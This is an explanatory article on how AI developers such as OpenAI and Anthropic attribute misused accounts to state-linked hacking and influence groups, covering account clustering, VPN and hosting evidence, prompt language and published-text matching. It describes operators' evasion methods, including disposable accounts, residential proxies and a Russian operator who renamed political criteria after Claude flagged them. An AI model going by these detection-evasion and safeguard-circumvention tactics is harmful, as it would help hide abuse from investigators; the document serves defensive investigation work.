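# Attributing AI Model Accounts to State-Linked Threat Groups

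## What an attribution claims and what an AI developer can see

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), regularly close accounts used for hacking, propaganda or surveillance. Sometimes they also announce who was using the accounts, such as a known hacking group, a state propaganda office or a contractor to a security agency. Security researchers call this an attribution, meaning a reasoned conclusion about who is behind an activity. No court reviews it. The developer works mostly from its own records and decides how much of its reasoning to publish.

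The practice of attributing AI accounts to state-linked groups is less than three years old. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), a joint disclosure with Microsoft that February, named five hacking groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered five influence operations, which are deceptive efforts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) put the year's total at more than 20 operations and networks by October. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, the last of them on GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including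 Russian espionage and a rocket workshop in Yemen. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October and covered one influence operation from Russia and one from Iran.

### Four claims in one announcement

An announcement that certain accounts belong to a government's hackers or propagandists runs four claims together:

1. The accounts share an operator, meaning the person or team using them.
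2. The operator is a particular person or team, in a particular place.
3. That person or team works for a particular organisation.
4. A government supports, pays or directs the work.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply, and developers have published cases that stop at every stage.

An account cluster is a set of accounts that investigators believe one person, team or organisation controls, so using the term already claims a shared operator. The evidence for that claim is often technical. In a case that Anthropic labels GTG-14022, two clusters were producing government briefings about Chinese dissidents. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal label for an actor it has seen abusing AI.) Anthropic connected the clusters through shared infrastructure, which is the network addresses, servers and services an operator uses, and had high confidence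 that one actor ran both. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with clients in the Chinese government.

An investigator can learn a lot about the people behind an account without learning who employs them. Anthropic judged that the operators of one espionage campaign, GTG-10007, probably lived in the Chinese city of Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates in computing, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic did not name an agency behind them. In other cases, the developer identifies only a country. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that "very likely originated in Russia" and promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. A handful of real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators.

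The organisation behind an operation can be much harder to establish than the country, as two clusters in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) show. Operators in both clusters wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, and OpenAI thought both groups were likely in China. It assessed that one group was likely part of the social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The other group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, asking for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. Asking about an organisation is even weaker evidence of belonging to it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), the Russian operators in OpenAI's October case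 asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian body. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any government or intelligence agency.

A named organisation may have no government behind it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Their coverage tended to favour the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic suspected that the work was for one or more paying customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that any government directed the work. In another case, the operator of a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood had given Claude a standing instruction file that named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic drew on that file to link the campaign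 to UAE government officials with high confidence.

"State-linked" covers any tie to a state, from shared aims to direct orders, and developers use several near-synonyms ("state-affiliated", "state-aligned", "state-nexus") without always saying which tie they mean. The ambiguity matters because a developer can be more confident about which government an operation is aligned with than about who is carrying it out. Anthropic described an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, without qualification, but judged only with low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state security organ, was doing the work. When the operators' employer is a state body, identifying the employer largely identifies the government too. For example, one of the Iranian institutions that Anthropic named sits under the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance.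 Operators' own claims about their backing are weak evidence. A Russian team building software for attack drones said it had funding from the Ministry of Defence, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers.

Some attributions instead identify who is behind an account through a threat group, a set of malicious activity that analysts track over time under one label. Midnight Blizzard, for instance, is Microsoft's label for a Russian espionage group. A developer that matches new accounts to such a label is claiming that the accounts continue activity already recorded under it. Linking the group to a state is a separate judgement, which someone else has usually made earlier and on different evidence.

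### What the developer's records contain

A developer's evidence is a by-product of running the service. The developer can keep a customer's sign-up date, email address or phone number, means of payment, and the network address used for each visit. It also has the prompts, uploaded files and model outputs. When the model works as an agent, running software on the user's behalf, the developer may also see its tool calls, which are the instructions it sends to other programs.

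Operators reveal a lot in this material. OpenAI says staff of the Chinese technology company uploaded a report on their own strategy, including how to set up social media accounts that platforms would not detect. The Russian espionage operator Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 had Claude run commands inside victims' systems, and the investigators could identify more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

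But the developer's records do not identify the person using the account. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so users there typically connect through a VPN, which relays their traffic through a server somewhere else. The developer then records that server's address instead of the user's. An operator can also use stolen credentials, in which case the account details are those of a victim. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on other people's API keys, the codes with which a customer's software calls a model, and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

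The developer also cannot see most of what happens after an output leaves the service. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how its models' content reaches an audience, and Anthropic says its visibility ends when an influence operation goes live. Developers learn of later events mainly when the user comes back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked for help editing status reports, from which OpenAI gathered that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. Anthropic similarly learned of a failed rocket test in Yemen when the engineers asked Claude, within hours, what had gone wrong.

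This kind of knowledge is second-hand, and an operator may be exaggerating for a boss or a client. The builders of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia had dashboards that showed millions of views and likes for their fake accounts. Anthropic could not verify the figures because the builders' own tools had produced them.

### What other observers see

A hacked organisation has the malicious file, the login from an unfamiliar address and the log of what left the network, all of which an AI developer may lack. But it usually sees the intruder's activity only on its own systems, and it rarely learns how the intruder chose it or who else was targeted.

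A social media platform also holds sign-up and network records for the fake profiles, and it can measure how many people a post reached. But it usually notices an operation only once the content is circulating, as Anthropic points out, whereas the operator may have used an AI model weeks earlier to choose targets and draft the material. Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman, OpenAI investigators quoted by CyberScoop, describe the AI developer's position as intermediate. Operators turn to the AI model after they have acquired email addresses and social media accounts and before they release finished posts or malware, so the developer's evidence complements that of the email and internet providers "upstream" and the distribution platforms "downstream".

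A developer has less evidence when it has to work outside its own records. OpenAI wanted to know whether a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data belonged with the second of its two Chinese clusters. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from its models, so it had no prompts or logins to compare. It relied on what an outsider could observe. The accounts dated from late 2025, had few or no followers, reposted the cluster's material, and once quoted the same stranger's post within hours of accounts from the cluster. OpenAI concluded that they were "likely" part of the same network. X could have tested that conclusion much more directly with its own login records.

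### From detection to disclosure

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out the company's procedure in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Anthropic detects misuse through automated tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group, led it to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan operation. Investigators then examine the activity to establish what the actor was doing and how, and attribute it "where the evidence allows". Anthropic bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its policies and safeguards, including its classifiers, the automated filters that flag or block misuse. It also shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public when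 it sees reason to. This often includes indicators, which are checkable traces such as a domain, a network address or the digital fingerprint of a file. Another company can search its own records for an indicator without accepting the attribution.

In practice, attribution does not always come before a ban. Anthropic describes the ban as coming first in its influence cases, and a developer can ban an account without naming who was behind it. One user in China had Claude draft the specification for an anti-torpedo weapon and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic believed the user had ties to a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not attribute the work to a specific entity. It banned the account anyway, because the user had broken its rules on weapons and on which countries it serves.

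### Why developers attribute at all

Even if a breach of the rules is enough for a ban, a developer still has reasons to attribute the account. The most practical is that the operator can keep using other accounts after one is banned. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to the Russian drone team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A filter for weapons software would have had no reason to flag those eight, so investigators could find them only by asking who was behind the ninth.

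Operators also return. One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic, expecting new accounts, built its detection around the operator's habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier disruption. The operation was using ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models, which gives developers a reason to tell one another whom they have banned. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* includes a commitment to notify other AI providers.

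A warning is also more useful to its recipients when it names a probable culprit. A company should expect a ransom demand if a criminal gang has copied its data, while a ministry breached by a foreign intelligence service has to assume that the intruder wants to stay unnoticed. Anthropic contacted both victims and authorities after it banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group. It also passed intelligence to government authorities about an Iranian actor who was compiling handbooks for targeting US naval forces.

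Developers can also have their own interests in publishing. The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 attacked data-centre construction, on which its business depends, and ChatGPT's reputation. OpenAI presented them as foreign interference in an American debate, although it judged that neither had gained much of an audience.

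## Linking accounts through network, payment and hosting records

An investigation often starts from a single suspicious account. To find the operator's other accounts, investigators search the developer's records for accounts that share details with it, such as a payment card or a network address. A match is stronger evidence when few unrelated people would share that detail.

### From one account to a cluster

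Developers do not publish their full procedure, but the general method is familiar from fraud investigation:

1. Investigators collect the identifying details of the starting account. These include the network addresses it connected from and when, its email address, phone number and payment card, its creation date, and technical details of the device or browser.
2. They search for other accounts with any of the same details.
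3. They count how many accounts share each detail and set aside those that large numbers of people have in common.
4. They check each remaining candidate for a further match that does not depend on the one that led to it.
5. They treat every account they accept as a new starting point, and repeat the search until it turns up nothing new.

A cluster can grow this way from one account to dozens, but errors accumulate. Suppose account A shares a card with B, B shares a phone number with C, and C shares a proxy with D. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 73% chance of being right. Investigators can limit these errors by comparing each new account with the whole cluster rather than only with the account that led to it.

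Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is unusually specific about the records used to link accounts. Three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The suspects were companies rather than state hackers, but accounts are grouped in much the same way in both cases. Anthropic compared network addresses, the technical details attached to each request and the infrastructure behind the traffic. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods, and their traffic rose and fell together. Unrelated customers would have no reason to do this, so the pattern suggested that someone was spreading one workload across many accounts.

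Timing can also link accounts that are never active together. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If a distinctive workload stops on one set of accounts and resumes on another soon after a ban, that is good evidence that the same customer is using both. It is weaker evidence that the customer controls the accounts, since some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as a reseller's accounts would.

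Operators know that platforms make these comparisons. A Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned in 2025 signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Alibaba's first pool relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary household connections. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report used "antidetect" browser profiles, which make one computer look like many, to create accounts in bulk on marketplaces and exchanges. Staff at the Chinese technology company that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 planned to create backup accounts and keep each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

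Such precautions remove the easiest links, but an operator has to maintain them across every account. They can also make the accounts stand out as a group, because few ordinary customers combine a throwaway address with a virtual card and a rented household connection. This combination is useful for enforcement because it suggests that someone is hiding, but many unrelated people hide in the same way.

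Creation dates are fairly good for checking whether accounts found by another route are linked. They are weak for finding accounts in the first place, because a large service gains many thousands of users every day and a search for accounts created in the same week returns mostly unrelated ones. OpenAI used posted articles to identify six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets, then found that all six were registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. Six pages set up independently over a year would almost never fall within the same two days.

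An operator can defeat this check by buying old accounts, because the creation date then reflects when a previous owner opened the account. The X account of a fake European news outlet, which OpenAI linked to a likely Chinese operation, was created in November 2014, tweeted for three days under a different name, and then stayed silent until mid-2024. A Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which posted content from a likely Russian operation, was originally called "Farmtown5", and OpenAI suspected that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

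### Ranking links by rarity

The table below orders common links from weakest to strongest, according to who else could plausibly share them.

| Shared detail | Who else could share it | Value as a link |
|---|---|---|
| Country of connection | Everyone in the country, and everyone whose VPN has a server there | Almost none |
| Exit server of a commercial VPN | Thousands of the VPN's customers | Very weak, but narrows a search |
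| Disposable email service, or the same week of creation | Thousands of new users | Very weak alone |
| Residential proxy address | The household, and everyone who rents the proxy | Weak, unless the times also match closely |
| Device or browser details | Owners of similar machines | Moderate, and better if the configuration is unusual |
| Phone number | Usually one person, but also successive customers of a number-rental service | Strong, unless the number is rented |
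| Payment card | Usually one person or company, but also a reseller's customers | Strong |
| Private server or hosting account | People with an administrator's access | Very strong |

The order can change from case to case. A VPN exit that a company runs only for its own staff is far better evidence than a phone number from a rental service. A stolen card, device or server is poor evidence of who the operator is.

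A shared VPN exit is a very weak link between accounts. Suppose that 20,000 accounts connect through one exit and 10 of them belong to the actor under investigation. An account picked at random from that exit has a 0.05% chance of being the actor's, and a ban on every account using the exit would include 19,990 that belong to other people.

Now suppose that all 10 of the actor's accounts use the same custom instruction file, a document that tells the model how to behave in every session, and that 1 in 100,000 unrelated accounts would have it too. On average, about 0.2 of the 19,990 unrelated accounts would have the file, compared with all 10 of the actor's. An account that has both the exit and the file would therefore be the actor's about 98% of the time.

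The file provides most of the evidence, but the VPN exit still matters. If investigators searched for the file across a service with 100 million accounts, they would expect about 1,000 unrelated matches, and only about 1% of the matching accounts would be the actor's. Searching only the 20,000 accounts that used the exit would eliminate nearly all of the unrelated matches, even though use of the exit is very weak evidence by itself.

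The 98% also depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is the figure of 1 in 100,000, which investigators can only estimate. If the actor had copied the file from a public website and 1 in 1,000 unrelated accounts had it, there would be about 20 false matches against the 10 true ones, and only a third of matches would be right. The second is that unrelated accounts on this VPN exit are no more likely than those elsewhere to have the file. This would be false if, for example, the exit were popular with a group of programmers who share the file. The two matches would then partly reflect the same fact, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

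### A shared VPN exit in two Chinese cases

Three Chinese surveillance operations that Anthropic groups under the label GTG-14021 show how an investigator can use a weak link without relying on it. Anthropic associated the first with a city's cyber police unit, which had Claude run a system for monitoring public sentiment in China. It associated the second with a police academy student, who used Claude to pick out ten private citizens for police "control", and the third with a local state security bureau, which produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad.

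Two of the three cases used the same exit server of a commercial VPN. This showed that traffic from both had passed through one machine, which any subscriber could use, but not that the users worked together, belonged to the same organisation or knew of each other. Claude is not available in China, so users there need a way around the block, and those who choose the same popular VPN will share its servers. If anything, this makes strangers in a blocked country more likely to share a network address than strangers elsewhere.

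Anthropic mentioned the shared exit only when describing its efforts to map the operations' "wider footprints", and did not present it as a reason for naming the police or the security bureau. The users' activity was much better evidence of an institutional tie, since one of them was querying a government surveillance database. The exit is useful as a lead because it gives investigators a list of accounts to examine for rarer evidence.

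More detailed records could have strengthened the link by showing that one account repeatedly logged off just as the other logged on, or that the VPN had assigned the exit to a single customer. Either finding would have ruled out many more unrelated users. Anthropic reported neither, and did not say which two of the three cases shared the exit.

### Seventy news sites behind one deployment

Hosting records can be much stronger evidence, as they were with LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic tracks that operation as GTG-54002. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries, with their own names, invented journalists and matching X accounts. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took opposite political sides for different audiences. A reader comparing two of them would have had little reason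 to suspect a common owner.

The operators had put all of the roughly 70 sites on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, meaning one running installation of the software that serves the pages. Anthropic used this to connect the sites to one operator account. The link is strong because adding a site to someone else's deployment normally requires the owner's access. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because cheap web hosts routinely put many unrelated customers on one server.

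Several other records were consistent with the same conclusion. The operators had registered the domains from France over ten weeks in mid-2025. Another network of more than 250 X accounts promoted the sites' articles and commented on them, and most of those accounts dated from June and July of that year. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. None of these facts would prove common control on its own. For example, news sites often republish the same agency story within minutes. But independent newsrooms on several continents would be unlikely to match in all these respects and also share a deployment.

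The deployment showed that one operator controlled the sites, but not who that operator was. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company but did not explain how it linked the account to the company. Hosting records also could not identify the paying customers, who did not need access to the server. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier and a sample of the sites, so a hosting company or a researcher can look for more sites on the same deployment.

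Operators make this kind of mistake because keeping sites separate takes a lot of work. Seventy sites on 70 unconnected hosting accounts would need 70 sets of payments, passwords and software updates. A single deployment lets a small team publish everywhere at once, but one discovery can expose the whole network. OpenAI also found that a website can lead to a larger case. Its investigation of the supposed Israeli research institute began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader operation built around the institute's site.

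### Servers and domains from earlier operations

Besides linking accounts to one another, investigators can link an account to an older operation if a prompt or uploaded file contains a domain name or server address already recorded in an intrusion or propaganda campaign. They extract these names and addresses from conversations, code and tool calls, and search for them in their own case files, published reports and lists from partner companies.

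Operators expose this material because they need help with it. The Russian-speaking malware developer used temporary email addresses, but when the program crashed, the developer pasted the code and the error report into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this revealed the live command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to direct infected machines.

A match of this kind needs careful interpretation, because people other than the attackers also handle an attacker's domains. A security analyst cleaning up after an intrusion may paste the same domain into the same model and ask what it does. The match alone shows only that the user knew of the domain. Investigators therefore have to ask what else the user could do with it:

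- **Control.** A user who has the server's password, changes its settings or uploads files to it is probably on the attacker's side. A user who only asks about it may not be.
- **Publicity.** If the user mentioned the server before anyone had published it, few outsiders could have known about it. Afterwards, anyone could have copied it from a report.
- **Dates.** Hosting companies reassign network addresses. A server that a threat group rented in 2023 may belong to an unrelated business two years later.

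In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that "used infrastructure related to" two known Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda (APT5) and Vixen Panda (APT15). In the published case, OpenAI did not explain what "related to" meant, including whether the users connected from the groups' servers or mentioned those servers in prompts. A login from a server that only the group controls would be strong evidence, much stronger than a login from a relay that the group once rented.

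The same case shows why it is difficult to infer a team from a network. OpenAI found that activity from the same networks fell into separate subsets. Some users researched organisations and technical topics and adapted scripts, while others administered Linux systems, developed software and set up infrastructure. They could be one organisation with a division of labour or several teams with a common supplier, and it is not possible to tell which from the network records alone.

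A user's description of a website can also link an account to a known operation. The user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also told ChatGPT about a website meant to publish sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognised the phrase as the logo of Revealscum, which it had linked in May 2024 to a Chinese influence operation called Spamouflage. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023.

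While editing reports on the work of the "cyber special operations" teams, the user described Revealscum as a site those teams had built. This is stronger evidence of a link than the phrase alone, which any visitor to the site could have repeated. The teams may still have been claiming credit for someone else's site. An X account that posted material from one of the Chinese clusters OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI called this insufficient to establish a connection between the cluster and the earlier operation. Anyone can copy an image in seconds without contacting the people who made it.

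The strongest matches involve systems that outsiders cannot reach. Anthropic found two separate Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or personnel but were both building tools for Arman, a central case-management system. One was working from Arman's source code. Because Arman was not open to the public, the units' access to it tied them both to one security apparatus.

Accounts that share no infrastructure may still be connected. Colleagues who work from home in different cities, for example, may not share a network address, payment card or device. Anthropic linked one influence operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, although the people involved "did not share account infrastructure". At least four of them worked for the movement's official media outlets, and all of them used the same AI agent platform.

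### Location where a service is blocked

Most users of a service that is open worldwide have no reason to hide their location, so it can be useful evidence. OpenAI judged that parts of the campaign behind the fake Argentine news pages very likely originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. Facebook, working independently from its own records, listed people in the same unusual combination of countries as managing the pages.

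This kind of evidence is mostly unavailable for China, Russia and Iran, the countries that appear most often in state-linked cases, because users there have to get around regional blocks. Anthropic also refuses to sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the pro-Russia accounts promoting the Israeli institute used VPNs to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's September report also used VPNs, and they registered and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers.

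Concealment, such as using a VPN, helps identify state-linked accounts only if state-linked operators are more likely than other users to do it. In a country where the service is available, a spy may be much more likely than a student to use a VPN. Where the service is blocked, both need one to reach it, so using a VPN doesn't help distinguish them. The same is true of a foreign phone number if the service requires a number from a supported country.

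Ordinary users in these countries can leave suspicious records. One scientist whom Anthropic banned connected from an unsupported region through a rented server in the United States, and signed up through a privacy-focused email provider with an automatically generated username, as a covert operator might well do. The scientist was planning bird flu experiments that Anthropic considered dangerous, but worked in what it called "a credible institutional context". Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with the state institutions of adversarial countries, and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

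The location on record can also be wrong. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Even a genuine household connection can mislead. OpenAI banned accounts whose behaviour matched that of North Korean workers who take remote technology jobs under false identities. The operators wanted people in the United States to receive company laptops, which the operators or their contractors would control from abroad, so an employer would see a real American address and device. OpenAI could not determine the locations or nationalities of the people using its models.

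Developers can ask for better evidence, such as proof of identity. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. But a student in Tehran and an Iranian intelligence officer may both be unable or unwilling to pass, so a failed check justifies a ban under the regional rules but doesn't show which of them was using the account.

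## Language and disclosures in prompts and files

Prompts and files can help distinguish users who may leave the same network records. A student and an intelligence officer in Tehran, for example, are unlikely to ask an AI model for the same things. The model's developer may have kept those requests, along with drafts and corrections that most other investigators never see. Investigators use four kinds of evidence from this material: the language of the prompts, official terms and document templates, users' statements about themselves, and generated text that later appears in public.

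### The language of the prompt

Operators usually write prompts in the language that suits them and request output in the language of their audience, so the output language is evidence about the target. In the operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, the operator spoke no Arabic and worked in Chinese. Anthropic's model translated the replies and wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, with no foreign phrasing for recipients to notice.

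Sometimes the script of a prompt is informative as well as its language. In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", users drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations with a Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting. They prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators were on the mainland. The script is better evidence against the cover story than for a mainland location, since many mainlanders live in Hong Kong and Singapore also uses Simplified characters.

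Prompt language narrows the population of possible operators, but all the languages common in state-linked cases are spoken across borders:

- **Russian.** The fake Argentine news pages belonged to a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Most of its users prompted in Russian, but OpenAI traced parts of the activity to Armenia, Uruguay, Kazakhstan and Argentina itself, and attributed none of it to a government.
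- **Persian.** The exiled People's Mojahedin also gave its AI agent instructions in Persian, so the language fits the Iranian government's propagandists and their opponents equally well. The exiles' wording was more distinctive. They replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the movement's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".
- **Chinese.** In a romance scam that very likely ran from Cambodia, workers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

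A change of language within an account can reveal more than the account's usual language does. The user behind the "Kenya Watchtower" page prompted mainly in English but sometimes pasted in edits and feedback in Russian, which they said came from a manager. This suggests that the user had a Russian-speaking boss. However, someone could also prompt in a language other than their own to mislead investigators, and a model makes this easy.

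### Official terms and document templates

Operators often paste their bureaucracy's vocabulary and paperwork into a model so that its output will match. In one case, GTG-14020, the users had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The documents had titles such as "personnel research drafts" and "clue reports". Each template required a section on the target's *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles". Anthropic identified this as a term for exploitable leverage that is used by the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that co-opts or pressures outside groups.

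The word alone would be weak evidence, because Chinese managers also use it for any practical means of getting something done. A form with a field for recording leverage over a cardinal has far fewer innocent uses. Templates are therefore generally better evidence than vocabulary. Anyone who reads Chinese state media can learn the official label "evil cult" for Falun Gong, but fewer people see an office's internal forms.

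Those people include suppliers. The operator of GTG-14022, the pair of linked clusters that produced briefings about dissidents, had Claude change "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around "human rights violations". Some of the briefings recommended enforcement action that only a state could take. Anthropic still thought a contractor was the more likely author, and a contractor writing for officials would naturally use their format. Similarly, another account produced Arabic briefings in the style of a government report. It belonged to or was working for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, so the style was a clue to the vendor's customers.

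Investigators also have to distinguish the user's role from the role the user gives the model. The GTG-14022 operator told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government. Users assign roles like this because they expect better answers, and a novelist or an academic could write the same instruction. A local state security bureau used a similar instruction in a manual on using AI for its daily briefings. A manual is better evidence that an institution is involved, because it suggests that colleagues will follow it.

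### What users say about themselves

Some users state their job. In the Cambodian scam, OpenAI found people who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". They had little reason to lie, since advice based on a false occupation would have been useless to them.

Users have more reason to lie when the truth might lead to a refusal. The Russian operator at the radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude score employees' articles partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring.

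Even users who truthfully state their job may not be acting for their employer. One user in the religious affairs case told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. They could have been using the model at work, earning money on the side or pursuing a private interest. Similarly, the student who picked out ten citizens for "control" was enrolled at a police academy, but that doesn't show that a police force asked for the list. To connect the job with the activity, investigators need to know who the work was for.

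### Three Iranian propaganda institutions

Anthropic had much more evidence for GTG-34001, a group of three accounts that it linked to three Iranian institutions. These were the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is under Iran's culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office in Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, which is part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

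The users used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. They probably did so because they were asking for campaign plans, operating manuals and ministerial papers, and a model can't draft a ministry's paper well unless the user specifies the ministry.

The supporting evidence differed between the three:

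- **ICCO.** The documents carried official ICCO branding. They included a nine-part plan for influence work abroad and complete organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.
- **The Mashhad command room.** Public sources confirmed the roles of its commander and its strategic architect. The two ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh (Catapult), in which dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports under invented personas.
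- **The Bina Observatory.** Anthropic linked the account to a director-level official through public sources and the account's own technical records.

Each item has a weakness by itself. Anyone can copy a logo into a footer, and an impostor can look up an official's name as easily as an investigator can. But an impostor would have little reason to spend many sessions on an institution's routine planning, and would have needed to produce technical records consistent with the official's identity. Anthropic also observed channels aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's ideological military force, distributing the content.

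Anthropic concluded that each user was working "within or on behalf of" the institution, which could include contractors. Investigators also shouldn't assume that users are who they write as. In the Bina case, the official repeatedly drafted messages as an IRGC spokesperson, but Anthropic linked the official to the observatory.

### Generated text that appears in public

Investigators can search the internet for distinctive sentences from a model's output. If an account generated a text before anyone published it, the text probably passed from the account to the publisher, directly or indirectly. If publication came first, the user may only have pasted in the article for translation. Longer matches are stronger evidence, because two people can easily write the same five-word insult but almost never the same paragraph.

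Small edits don't necessarily hide a match. In the Rudnev campaign, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, and it appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. OpenAI found another article online that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em-dashes, which readers often associate with AI. A Ghanaian website published an article from the "Kenya Watchtower" user with the dashes missing, which garbled the text.

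Such matches were central to GTG-24015, in which Anthropic removed four accounts that were supplying content to Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Another, a contractor with links to Russia, wrote in Spanish for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. A third worked for a Russian state-owned outlet and used Claude to prepare screen captions and voice-over scripts from newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

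The matches varied in strength. One text appeared word for word on a Telegram channel called Sputnik Moldova 2.0, where it received about 2,000 views, and Anthropic found no other exact copy of it. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account also matched exactly. RIA Novosti, another state outlet, ran headlines that differed slightly from Claude's, which is weaker evidence because editors covering the same story often write similar headlines. Anthropic also confirmed that material from the state-outlet employee went on air at least once.

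Anthropic had high confidence that the users had passed their work to state-owned and state-funded media, which published it. The Russian state openly owns or funds these outlets, so no further evidence was needed to connect them to it. The matches are weaker evidence that the outlets employed the users, since a former editor or a contractor may be selling articles one at a time. They also can't show whether the outlets' managers knew the users were using Claude, and Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had gone through it.

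The link between an AI account and whoever publishes its text is even less clear when the text appears on social media accounts with no declared owner. In its "Fish Food" case, OpenAI studied users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar. Six matches from one batch can't be a coincidence, so the accounts must have had a common source. But OpenAI could not establish how the text reached them, and they also seemed to post material that its models had not written. One team may have run all six accounts, or Rybar may have supplied comments to separate owners.

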